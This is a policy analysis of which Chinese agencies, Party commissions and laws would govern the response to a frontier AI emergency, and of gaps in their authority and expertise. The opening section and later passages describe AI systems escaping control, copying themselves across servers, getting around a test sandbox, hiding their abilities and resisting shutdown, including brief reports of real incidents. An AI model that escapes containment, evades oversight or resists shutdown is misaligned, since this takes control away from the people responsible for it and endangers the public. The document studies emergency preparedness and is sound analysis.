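# Which Chinese agencies would lead the response to a frontier AI emergency

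## What a frontier AI emergency is and how China organises emergency command

A frontier AI emergency is a sudden event in which a highly capable AI system causes or threatens serious harm on a national scale, through misuse, failure or loss of control. China has long had a system for managing emergencies such as earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics, and since 2025 its leaders have called for one that covers AI. China's published rules do not appear to put any single body in command of an AI emergency. Several ministries, the internet regulator and at least three Communist Party commissions each hold part of the authority.

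Three cases illustrate the range of possible emergencies. The most familiar is a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI agents, which find flaws in the software of a power grid or payment system and exploit them faster than engineers can patch them. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to the country's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Critical information infrastructure means networks and systems, such as those of power, finance and transport, whose failure would seriously harm national security or public welfare.

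Another case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's or operator's control and nobody can readily stop or correct it. A 2024 safety framework, produced under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, described an extreme version in which a future AI obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself and competes with humans for control. In the 2025 edition, a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence comes first. Incidents so far have been much smaller. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped and carried out an intrusion that the model-hosting platform Hugging Face had to investigate, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. According to public accounts, neither was a national emergency, but they make the scenario harder to dismiss.

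The last case is a pathogen that someone makes with an AI system's help. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) treats AI help with weapons of mass destruction as one of two main routes to an AI catastrophe, alongside loss of control. Doctors would see patients with an unfamiliar disease, and it could be some time before anyone connected the disease with a chatbot.

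Frontier AI emergencies differ from ordinary AI failures in scale. Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, a threshold they consider consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan. A credible threat of harm on that scale is enough to count as an emergency. A chatbot outage that lasts an afternoon does not qualify, nor does a coding assistant deleting one firm's database.

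A content violation, where a model produces text or images that Chinese rules forbid, does not normally qualify either, though much of China's AI regulation developed around content. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, the country's first comprehensive regulation of public-facing generative AI, providers whose services could sway public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values". The CAC has more practice in controlling AI models than any other regulator, but most of that practice has been with content. Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, that the CAC spent most of the past five years on the political risks of what models produce, and turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of agents only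 in the last two years or so.

### Party, state and rank

China has parallel Party and state hierarchies, in which the Party sets policy and the state carries it out. At every level down to the small town, the Party leader outranks the government leader, so a provincial Party secretary outranks the governor. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes the top of this structure. The highest decision-making body is the Politburo Standing Committee, made up of seven men. They also sit on the 23-member Politburo, whose members all belong to the 205-member Central Committee. Li Qiang, who ranks second on the Standing Committee, is also premier and therefore heads the State Council, the cabinet, which has 21 ministries and three ministry-level commissions. The armed forces answer to the Party, not the cabinet, through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

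The Party commissions sit between the Standing Committee and the ministries. They are bodies of senior leaders that set policy across several ministries. They descend from "leading groups", which linked the top few leaders to the bureaucracy in the 1980s. Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, noted that these groups did not appear on organisation charts and that nobody announced their members. Xi has since given the groups' successors ultimate responsibility for his priority policies, and he chairs many of these bodies himself. The political scientist Elizabeth Perry, in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, describes their purpose as overcoming competition between agencies and territories.

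A commission acts through a permanent office, which is sometimes an agency with other duties. The CAC is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Standing Committee. Sheehan calls the CAC's position "a quite direct line to real power", though a chart of ministries would not show it. The Ministry of Science and Technology has likewise been the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission since 2023.

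It is less clear whether a commission may run an emergency. In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed regulations for the Party's central coordinating bodies. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025), these bodies are to plan, discuss and oversee major tasks, but "must avoid taking over others' functions". On paper, then, a commission sets direction and the ministries carry it out. The article does not mention emergencies, when setting direction and commanding the response can become the same thing within a day.

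Below the top, a body can command lower-ranked bodies in its own line of authority but not its equals. *Understanding China's Political System* (Lawrence and Martin, 2012) points out that ministries are equal in rank to one another and to provincial governments. A ministry therefore could not order a province to cut the power to a data centre, or another ministry to take a payment network offline. It would have to persuade them or appeal to a superior that both share. Some provinces also have more political weight than their formal rank implies. When Lawrence and Martin wrote, six provincial Party secretaries sat on the Politburo, which put them among the two dozen or so most powerful officials in the country.

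Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg made this feature central to a theory of Chinese policymaking in 1988, in the study to which Brødsgaard traces the term "fragmented authoritarianism". They argued that authority below the peak of the system is fragmented and disjointed. Rank and the division of functions mean that a decision often needs the consent of many bodies, none of which has authority over the rest, so policy comes out of bargaining among them. Later scholars revised the account, and in 2009 Andrew Mertha added activists, journalists and lawyers to the participants. Lieberthal cautioned, in the volume he edited with Lampton, that the evidence came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, and that no scholar had gained enough access to the civilian security organs, such as the police and the intelligence service, to say much about them. Those organs would matter a good deal in an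 AI emergency. A larger objection is that the system has changed. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Embedded Authoritarianism in the Xi Jinping Era* argues that Xi has drawn authority back into the Party's hands, and Perry calls his goal "fused authoritarianism", a disciplined Party under the command of one leader. Yet she also cites Alfred Chan's biography of Xi, in which lower levels still evade central policies and Xi complains of officials who disobey orders. The two accounts are easier to reconcile for emergencies than for policymaking in general, because recentralisation should make a dispute quicker to settle once it reaches the top, but probably does much less to shorten the hours or days before it gets there.

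### The Emergency Response Law

China's main statute on emergencies is the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), the Emergency Response Law, whose revised text took effect in November 2024. It defines an emergency as a sudden natural disaster, accident, public health event or "social safety" event that causes or may cause serious harm to society and calls for emergency measures. The measures it prescribes for social safety events are largely those for riots and violent clashes. AI emergencies are not a separate type. The law mentions AI once, as a technology the state should use more in responding to emergencies.

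The law divides the work into four phases:

- **Prevention and preparedness.** The State Council and its departments draw up emergency plans, local governments survey and register hazards, and organisations of every kind must look for dangers on their own premises.
- **Monitoring and early warning.** Anyone who discovers an emergency, or signs that one may be coming, must report it at once. Officials may not delay, falsify or conceal reports. Governments issue warnings in four colours, from blue up to red.
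- **Response and rescue.** The government in charge activates a response at one of four levels and sends in rescue teams. In an accident, for example, it may restrict the use of equipment, close sites and halt business activity that could make the harm worse. It may also requisition property.
- **Recovery and reconstruction.** The same government lifts the emergency measures, assesses the damage, establishes the cause and reports to the level above.

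Zhang and colleagues note that China has used this sequence for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents, and that the national cybersecurity standards committee recently adopted it for generative AI. Some phases suit AI emergencies better than others. Governments know how to monitor a river or a chemical plant, but the warning signs of an AI emergency may be only in a company's logs.

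An emergency's type determines which departments handle it, and its severity determines which level of government does. Health, police and emergency management departments each act within their own remit. If the law on infectious diseases has a rule for an outbreak, that rule prevails over the general statute. Natural disasters, accidents and public health events have four grades of severity: general, relatively major, major and especially major. The National People's Congress provided no such grades for social safety events.

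The county where the event occurs has to act first and report upward immediately, skipping a level if necessary. If the county cannot contain the harm, the government above it takes over. Escalation means passing an incident to a higher level of government or Party and raising the response to match. If an event crosses a boundary, the government above both areas is responsible, or the governments above each area are jointly responsible. The State Council, led by the premier, decides on the response to especially major emergencies and can set up a national command body if it sees the need.

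That body solves the problem of equal rank. Under Article 20, its orders have the same force as those of the government that created it, so ministries and provinces must follow a national command body's orders as they would the State Council's. Without such a body, a ministry has less authority, even if another law or regulation makes it responsible for a given kind of emergency. Local governments must then actively cooperate with the ministry and give it necessary support, but this is less than a duty to obey its orders.

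The law requires command bodies in provinces and counties to include the head of the government, the heads of the relevant departments, and officers from the fire service, the army and the armed police. It doesn't specify a chair or any members for the national body, so the choice of lead agency (the one that commands or coordinates the others) depends on more specific plans or on a decision made at the time. The Party can also step in, because Article 4 places all emergency work under its leadership.

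An AI emergency does not fit neatly into this scheme. The CPC Central Committee and State Council's national emergency plan of February 2025, the *国家突发事件总体应急预案*, classes cybersecurity incidents as accidents, which covers a cyberattack. An engineered pathogen would look like a public health event, at least at first. A model that had escaped its developer and was copying itself between servers has no obvious type, and the rule that the county acts first makes little sense when the model is running in several provinces at once. On a plain reading of the rule about boundaries, such a case would go to the State Council almost immediately, provided someone recognised what it was.

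### Xi Jinping's call in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. It holds study sessions on various topics roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures, the members discuss, and Xi gives a speech that officials across the system read for instructions. Most of the AI speech concerned chips, software, talent and industrial use. In a paragraph on risk, Xi called for "systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

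Specialists disagreed about how much this changed. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI noted that the leadership had never called AI's risks "unprecedented" before, and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a senior document. They also found earlier mentions of similar mechanisms in 2021 ethics guidelines and the national emergency plan. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was more struck by how closely the message followed what the Party had been saying for years, with no reference to large language models or human-level general AI. Xi named no technologies or scenarios, so it is unclear whether he had anything like an escaped model in mind. He was more direct in July 2026, when he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

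The phrase about emergency response is still significant because it made preparing for AI emergencies a task set by the top leadership. But in the published account, Xi did not assign the task to any ministry or commission, which leaves open who would be in charge if an AI system began to do serious harm across the country.

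## The bodies with a claim to lead and what each can order

At least seven state agencies have some claim to lead the response to a frontier AI emergency. Four of them can order a company to stop what it is doing: the CAC, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS, the national police), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of State Security (MSS, the civilian intelligence service). The Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM), the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency) have much less direct control over AI systems, although the NDRC reportedly coordinates AI policy among the others. Lawmakers created most of these powers to deal with other problems, such as banned content, hacking or espionage. An agency can use them only if the emergency is similar enough to the problem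 the power was meant for.

### Agencies that can order a company to stop

The CAC has the most direct authority over AI companies. In 2014 the State Council authorised it to manage online content nationwide, and the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, made it the coordinator of network security work. The Interim Measures of 2023 extended its authority to generative AI. Officials who inspect a provider under these rules can make it explain the source and scale of its training data and how its algorithms work, and the provider must give them the data and technical help they need. They can order the provider to suspend the service if a breach of the rules is serious or the provider will not correct it.

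The CAC can move quickly when it has legal grounds. On 2 July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, it announced a security review and barred Didi from registering new users. By 4 July it had ordered app stores to remove Didi's app.

The CAC's authority over an unreleased model is less clear, because the Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A model that escaped from a laboratory during testing would probably fall outside them. The CAC would have to rely on the Cybersecurity Law, which applies to anyone who runs a network but mostly concerns attacks, leaks and faults. An amendment in force since January 2026 adds the law's first mention of AI and commits "the state" to stronger risk monitoring and security supervision, but does not specify which agency is responsible.

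The CAC can draw technical advice from CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, which monitors and warns of network threats, and from TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards. The CAC's interest in severe risks has grown. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, and that TC260 had a third edition of its safety framework. But the agency's roots are in propaganda. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an Asia Society briefing on the US-China AI talks.

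The police can enter a data centre and seize its servers, which would be difficult for the CAC. Chinese criminal procedure lets them seize evidence when they investigate a suspected crime, and breaking into computer systems is a crime. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give the police and the MSS technical support in criminal and national security cases. State Council regulations from 1994 allow the MPS to issue special orders on specific matters of computer security in an emergency, and let the police shut down a system for repairs if its operator has broken the security rules.

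The police, through the Ministry of Public Security's Cybersecurity Protection Bureau (the 11th Bureau), run a network registration system that would be useful in a crisis. Under the ministry's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020), operators grade their networks by how important they are and how much harm their destruction would do. They register every network at the second level or above with the police, and must commission a yearly security assessment for those at the third level or above. Regulators in sectors such as energy, transport and finance decide which systems count as critical information infrastructure and report them to the ministry. The police should therefore know who runs the important systems in a city and whom to call. Their files would help less in judging the danger from a particular model, because the grade depends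 on what a network is used for. Asia Society reports that the ministry is paying more attention to AI-related vulnerabilities.

MIIT's strength is its authority over the telecoms carriers. Its 2017 rules on threats to the public internet allow it and its provincial offices to tell carriers, internet companies and domain registrars to block malicious addresses or stop serving them. If a model were copying itself from one rented server to the next, this might be the most useful power any agency has, provided somebody could supply the addresses. MIIT also has the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that tests AI models. MIIT's weakness is partly that it exists to develop industry, so it might be reluctant to halt the products of companies it has spent years promoting, even in an emergency.

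The MSS has the clearest power to act without going through the other agencies. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, it normally notifies the responsible department when it finds a network attack or similar risk linked to espionage, and that department orders the company to act. If delay would seriously harm national security, the MSS can itself order the company to fix a flaw, stop a transmission or suspend a service, and it informs the other departments. Its officers can also inspect electronic equipment, and can seize it if the owner fails to remove a danger to national security.

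The condition is a link to espionage, which the law defines broadly enough to cover network attacks by foreign spy agencies on government bodies and critical infrastructure. A Chinese model that escaped through a Chinese company's mistake would meet it only if officials suspected foreign involvement, as they might well in the first hours. Sheehan notes that the MSS takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, and outside researchers widely identify the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center as the ministry's technical arm. But an intelligence service is poorly placed to run a public response in which hospitals, banks and local governments all need instructions.

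### Agencies that plan, fund and rescue

MEM's name makes it the obvious candidate to lead, but its powers over physical sites may not extend to an AI emergency. The government created it in 2018 by merging responsibilities for natural disasters and industrial accidents, and it has a national command headquarters, rescue teams and offices across the country. Under the Work Safety Law, its inspectors can stop work and seal or seize unsafe equipment. If a company ignores an order to stop and there is a real danger of an accident, they can have the supplier cut off its electricity. Few other powers come as close to letting an agency shut down an AI system directly. But the law covers accidents at work, and a cloud company could reasonably argue that a data centre with sound wiring and working sprinklers is not an unsafe workplace.

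MEM's public work on AI is almost entirely about using it. *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model* (Jiang, 2025) describes Jiu'an, which the ministry built on DeepSeek's language model and released to emergency offices nationwide in March 2025. The system identifies hazards in photographs that inspectors take of a site, and during the flood season it scanned live video and issued warnings when it detected flooding. A ministry official called it the "intelligent brain" of the national emergency command headquarters. He discussed mines, chemicals and floods, but did not mention AI as a possible source of emergencies. Because Jiu'an depends on DeepSeek, a serious fault in DeepSeek's models could also affect the headquarters that has to coordinate the rescue.

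The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has the weakest claim to lead the response. It funds research and advises the leadership on science, and officials have described it to Sheehan as China's counterpart to the White House science office. It led the 2017 national AI plan and the early push for compulsory ethics reviews, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) took the lead on the final review regulation in 2025. MOST can withhold research money from a laboratory, but it has no evident power to make a company switch off a running model.

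According to Sheehan, the leadership decided after ChatGPT appeared that China had fallen alarmingly far behind the United States, and gave the NDRC the task of coordinating AI policy across ministries. The government published no document assigning it this role. Sheehan has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a working group drawn from several agencies, but he couldn't confirm it, and he doesn't know how well the coordination works. Some public evidence supports his account. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has appeared second among the signatories of key AI regulations, and it leads the implementation of "AI+", the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy.

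The NDRC coordinates policy over months, which is different from coordinating an emergency response over hours, and its unpublished mandate is a poor basis for giving the police orders. It also focuses on growth, and Asia Society observes that its AI work is mostly about data centres and industrial policy and that it is not primarily a technical agency. It could still contribute useful knowledge in a crisis, because it plans the national computing network and its staff should know where the large data centres are. It oversees the National Energy Administration, which deals with the power companies that supply those data centres.

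Each agency also answers to at least one senior leader, which affects how easily its warnings reach the top. Cai Qi oversees the CAC through the Party, while Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing is responsible for MIIT and emergency management. The MPS and the MSS come under the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which Chen Wenqing, a former minister of state security, took over in 2022. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, is responsible for MOST and formally for the NDRC, though Vice-Premier He Lifeng used to run the NDRC and its current head is his protégé.

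| Body | Orders it can give | Technical arm | Leader above it | What it lacks in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Suspend a public AI service, remove an app, demand data on a model | CNCERT, TC260 | Cai Qi | Clear power over unreleased models |
| MPS | Seize servers in a criminal case, shut down an insecure system | Cybersecurity Protection Bureau | Chen Wenqing | Known experience of testing frontier models |
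| MIIT | Have carriers block addresses and domain names | CAICT | Zhang Guoqing | Distance from the companies it promotes |
| MSS | Inspect and seize equipment, suspend a service in an urgent espionage case | Security evaluation centre | Chen Wenqing | A mandate for accidents with no foreign link |
| MEM | Close an unsafe site, have its electricity cut off | National command headquarters | Zhang Guoqing | Authority over networks and knowledge of AI risks |
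| NDRC | Few that would stop a running model | National Data Administration | Ding Xuexiang, with He Lifeng's influence | A published mandate to coordinate |
| MOST | None evident over a running model | Expert committees | Ding Xuexiang | Powers of enforcement |

### Three Party commissions and the military

Party commissions normally instruct agencies rather than giving orders to companies themselves. Agency officials then use the legal powers described above. Three commissions could plausibly give such instructions in an AI emergency.

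The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission has the most direct route to ordering an AI company to act. Its office is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can turn the commission's decision into an order without going through another ministry. The commission began in 2014 as a leading group under Xi Jinping and became a commission in 2018. Sheehan writes that Cai Qi has replaced Xi as its chair. Asia Society does not call Cai the chair, but its account is compatible with Sheehan's, since it places Cai on the commission and above the whole cyberspace system. The change probably weakens the commission less than it might seem, because Cai ranks fifth in the Party and Asia Society expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach the top quickly through him.

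On paper, the Central National Security Commission has a stronger claim to direct a crisis. Under the National Security Law of 2015, when a major event endangers national security, ministries and local authorities activate their emergency plans under the unified arrangements of the "central national security leadership body". Specialists take this to mean the commission. The law doesn't mention AI emergencies, and somebody would first have to decide that the event endangered national security. An AI-driven attack on the power grid surely would, but an epidemic of unknown origin might look like only a health problem for weeks.

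This provision is hard to reconcile with the State Council's authority over especially major emergencies, or with the Party's 2025 rule against coordinating bodies doing other bodies' work. The conflict may matter less in practice, because the same few people lead each structure. Xi was the commission's chairman when it met in May 2023, with Premier Li Qiang, Zhao Leji and Cai Qi as his deputies, and he appears to still hold the post. The meeting called for better security governance of AI. The commission publishes very little beyond short reports of such meetings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has a duty officer on call overnight. It has no known technical arm for testing models and would depend on the MSS, the police and the CAC for its information.

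The Central Science and Technology Commission dates from the 2023 reorganisation, which was meant to put science policy under closer Party control. Sheehan names Ding Xuexiang as its chair and Yin Hejun, the minister of MOST, as director of its office. It guides national programmes in AI, semiconductors and data infrastructure. Nothing known about its mandate suggests a role in commanding an emergency, but it could find scientists to explain to the leadership what an unfamiliar system can do.

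The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces and sets the security rules for their networks, so neither the CAC nor the police could order a military laboratory to disconnect a model. Soldiers help in civilian emergencies, but on the orders of the State Council and the Central Military Commission. The military also monitors commercial AI independently. According to Asia Society, the commission's science and technology arm has run "rapid response groups" since 2018 that track private breakthroughs in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an and connect them with military users. A warning about a dangerous model could therefore reach Xi through the military even if no civilian agency had seen it.

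### Where the mandates overlap

The CAC and the MPS share responsibility for network security. State Council regulations of 2021 on critical information infrastructure put the police in charge of guiding and supervising its protection, "under the overall coordination" of the CAC. Each sector's regulator is responsible for the systems in its sector. If AI agents attacked a provincial power grid, the police would hold the records and investigate, the energy regulator would be responsible for the grid's protection, and the CAC would coordinate both without outranking either. This works well when the agencies agree on what to do, but the CAC has no obvious way to settle a dispute, such as whether to disconnect a control system that investigators want to keep watching.

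The CAC's responsibilities overlap with MIIT's on AI services and data, partly because of an incomplete reorganisation. In 2018 the Party moved the centre that runs CNCERT from MIIT to the CAC, but MIIT kept its provincial communications offices, which deal with the carriers. The CAC, which hears about network threats first, may therefore need MIIT's staff to have them blocked. MIIT also co-signed the Interim Measures on AI services and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. The Data Security Law of 2021 makes each industry's regulator responsible for data in its own sector, so MIIT oversees industrial and telecoms data, while the CAC coordinates the security of data on networks. In 2023 some of the CAC's authority over data passed to the new National Data Administration under the NDRC. A company that had lost control of a model might have to explain its training data to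 one regulator and its server logs to another.

Both the MPS and the MSS can claim the lead when an attack seems to come from abroad, and both have done so in public. In April 2025 the police in Harbin announced that they were seeking three people who they said worked for the US National Security Agency, over attacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the MSS accused the same agency of attacking China's National Time Service Centre. No published rule explains why the police led in one case and the MSS in the other. Deciding who leads may be even harder when AI agents carry out the attack, because the traffic could come from hijacked computers in a dozen countries and the agents could be acting for a foreign state, a criminal or nobody.

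The NDRC and MOST overlap on AI policy, though the lead is fairly clearly shifting from MOST to the NDRC. MOST wrote and ran the 2017 national plan, and the NDRC runs the plan that replaced it at the centre of policy in 2025. Their rivalry matters least during an emergency, since neither body has much power to stop a model, but it might influence the advice leaders hear afterwards about when to switch systems back on.

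Chinese agencies sometimes deal with overlaps by acting together. On 16 July 2021, two weeks after the CAC opened its review of Didi, officials from seven agencies, including the CAC, the MPS, the MSS and the transport and tax authorities, moved into the company's offices. The case suggests that the CAC can lead a joint operation with the security services. But Didi was a single company with a known address, it was not resisting, and the two-week delay did little harm.

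### The expertise-authority gap

The authority to give an order is of limited use if an agency's officials cannot tell what the AI system is doing. An Asia Society briefing describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the bodies that know most about testing models often lack the power to regulate, and those with the power lack the specialists. It finds the same problem in Washington, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from the leading American companies but cannot stop a release. The briefing concludes that no single Chinese body both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority across the areas they affect.

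CNCERT doesn't fit this theory well, because its expertise and the authority of its parent, the CAC, are in the same chain of command. Its engineers can report an attack to the CAC, which can turn the finding into an order without asking another ministry. CNCERT also helped write the AI safety framework and works with the CAC on the security of AI models. The gap between expertise and authority therefore looks fairly narrow for an AI-driven cyberattack. But CNCERT's main skill is in networks. It would probably notice a flood of malicious traffic, whether a person or an AI was behind it. There is no public evidence that it could examine a model and establish whether the model was hiding its abilities or trying to avoid shutdown, which officials would need to know in a case of loss of control.

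The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study that drew on dozens of interviews. Its leaders presented it in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit, as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. CnAISDA does not test models, but several of its members do, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their tests check for answers that would damage China's image, while others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer et al. found that the quality of this work was sometimes hard to judge.

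Its place in the government is also unclear. Singer and colleagues found the claim of official support credible but could not establish the exact relationship. Sheehan was told that the association comes under the NDRC, after parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it in 2024. If that is right, China's best-known group of AI safety experts belongs to an agency that can't order a model's suspension. In an emergency, the association's members would more likely act through their own institutions. CAICT has the best route, since it belongs to MIIT, which can have network addresses blocked. The Shanghai laboratory's scientists would have to find an official willing to listen. This may not be difficult, since several of the network's leading figures are well connected, but relying on personal contacts makes for a fragile emergency plan.

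Asia Society also notes that Chinese testers do not seem to work as closely inside AI companies as their American counterparts do, or to have channels with the police for testing models under classified conditions. Both would be valuable before an emergency. Once one has begun, the engineers who built the model will understand it best, and the Interim Measures already require companies that offer AI services to the public to help inspectors. That help could make up for much of what the testers lack within hours, but the government would then depend on the company whose mistake it is investigating.

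### Whom Beijing sends to talk about AI risk

China's talks with the United States give some indication of which officials the leadership puts forward on dangerous AI. At the first government dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese account. Yang headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so China had given the job to a specialist in American relations. The delegation also included MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, listed here in the order Sheehan takes from the Chinese account. The list did not include the police, the MSS, MEM or the armed forces.

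In 2026 economic officials took a larger part in the talks. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the Foreign Ministry still made the announcement that the two countries had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But Sheehan cites reports that Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, had helped to arrange it. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) records that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a delegation to New York on 20 September for trade talks with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and that the two sides also discussed AI. Four days later the Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. By 28 September the Foreign Ministry was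 again speaking for China, and told reporters that Beijing was ready to continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua.

The delegations to the AI talks are better evidence of whom Beijing trusts to deal with Americans than of who would run an AI emergency. He Lifeng took part largely because Bessent did, so his presence does not show that he would run the response. Trump had put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations from which the AI talks grew, and Sheehan had predicted that China would send Bessent's usual counterpart. Asia Society warns more generally that China's negotiators may not control the institutions that matter. In its view, the Foreign Ministry has neither the rank nor the technical capacity to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the police.

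A planned US-China communication channel for AI incidents could make the question of who is in command more pressing. The two governments agreed in late September to set it up and to hold their next dialogue in November, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They treated military crisis communications as separate work, which they agreed to speed up, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). People on the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that the November talks would take up specific issues. The practical ones, listed in its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, are what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how soon, and what should happen if a government fails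 to report one.

Bessent similarly described the plan in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) as a direct alert channel for serious incidents and an exchange of testing methods. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) names no agency to do the coordinating. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. On 24 November, a caption on Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month.

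If the United States warned Beijing that a model had copied itself onto servers in Guizhou, the warning would be of little use until it reached someone who could have the servers disconnected. A diplomat or trade official who received it would need to know whom to contact.

### A new office in the draft laws

Some Chinese scholars propose addressing the division of authority by creating another agency. Since 2023, a team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, has circulated a "model law" on AI that would set up a National AI Office as the lead regulator and require companies to get permits for AI activities listed as the riskiest. The proposal would give one body both a reason to hire model testers and the power to act on their findings, so it addresses the gap between expertise and authority more directly than any rule now in force.

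An office with a ministry's rank could regulate AI companies, but in an emergency it would still have to ask the police, MIIT and the provinces for help, unless the State Council or the Party gave it temporary authority over them. The scholars' proposals have not become law. Experts were still producing drafts in October 2026, when Concordia AI covered the latest one, so for now an official facing an AI emergency would have to work with existing agencies.

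## The 2025 National Emergency Response Plan

The Emergency Response Law leaves much of the detail to emergency plans. The most senior of these is the National Emergency Response Plan, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued jointly in February 2025. It replaced a State Council plan from 2005. Peking University's urban governance institute noted in a newsletter, *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力* (2025), that this was the first new version in nearly 20 years and had a higher rank. A joint document binds Party committees as well as governments, and the text mentions the two together almost everywhere. Xinhua called the text it published the plan's "main contents", so the full version may include provisions that outsiders have not seen.

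This general plan sits above specialised plans, each for one kind of emergency, and departmental plans. It leaves them to define what triggers each level of national response and exactly what each department must do.

### Where AI appears

AI appears once in the published text, in a long list of things that local authorities and government departments should monitor for early signs of anything that could cause an emergency. No single department is responsible for monitoring AI. The list starts with weather, rivers and earthquakes and continues through objects in space, traffic, crowds, infectious diseases, animal epidemics, plant pests and "financial anomalies". Its last two entries are network data security and AI safety, which could equally be translated as "AI security" because Chinese has one word for both.

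English-language accounts of the plan differ slightly from the Chinese text. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) says the plan lists AI alongside cybersecurity, but the Chinese term is the narrower "network data security". Zhang and colleagues write that the plan lists AI security "incidents", a word it does not use there, and infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. They may be, but the list also includes plant pests, so it is weak evidence of this. Concordia AI's more modest reading, that AI is becoming part of emergency planning, fits the text better.

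The plan's classification of emergencies does not mention AI. It uses the same four categories as the National People's Congress' Emergency Response Law. The accident category includes factory explosions, oil spills and nuclear accidents, as well as cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents. The plan lists only the main examples in each category, so officials could treat an AI failure as an accident without amending it. But because the plan assigns responsibility by type of emergency and has no type for AI, no department would be responsible for an AI emergency until officials classified it as another type.

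The choice of category could put very different agencies in charge:

| Category | AI emergency that might fit | Department the plan makes responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Accident: network or data security | AI agents break into a power company's network | CAC |
| Accident: work safety | An AI control system causes an explosion at a chemical plant | MEM |
| Public health event | Someone releases a pathogen designed with AI | National Health Commission |
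| Social safety event: crime or terrorism | A group uses AI agents to attack several cities | MPS |

Some emergencies would fit more than one row, such as an AI-driven attack on a power grid, which is both a cybersecurity incident and a crime. The published text does not specify who decides the classification. Local officials would usually make the first judgement, since they have to verify and assess incoming reports, and each report must describe the nature of the event. An official who hears that a hospital's computers have failed will probably record a computer failure. Discovering that an AI system caused it might take days, and by then another department may be in charge.

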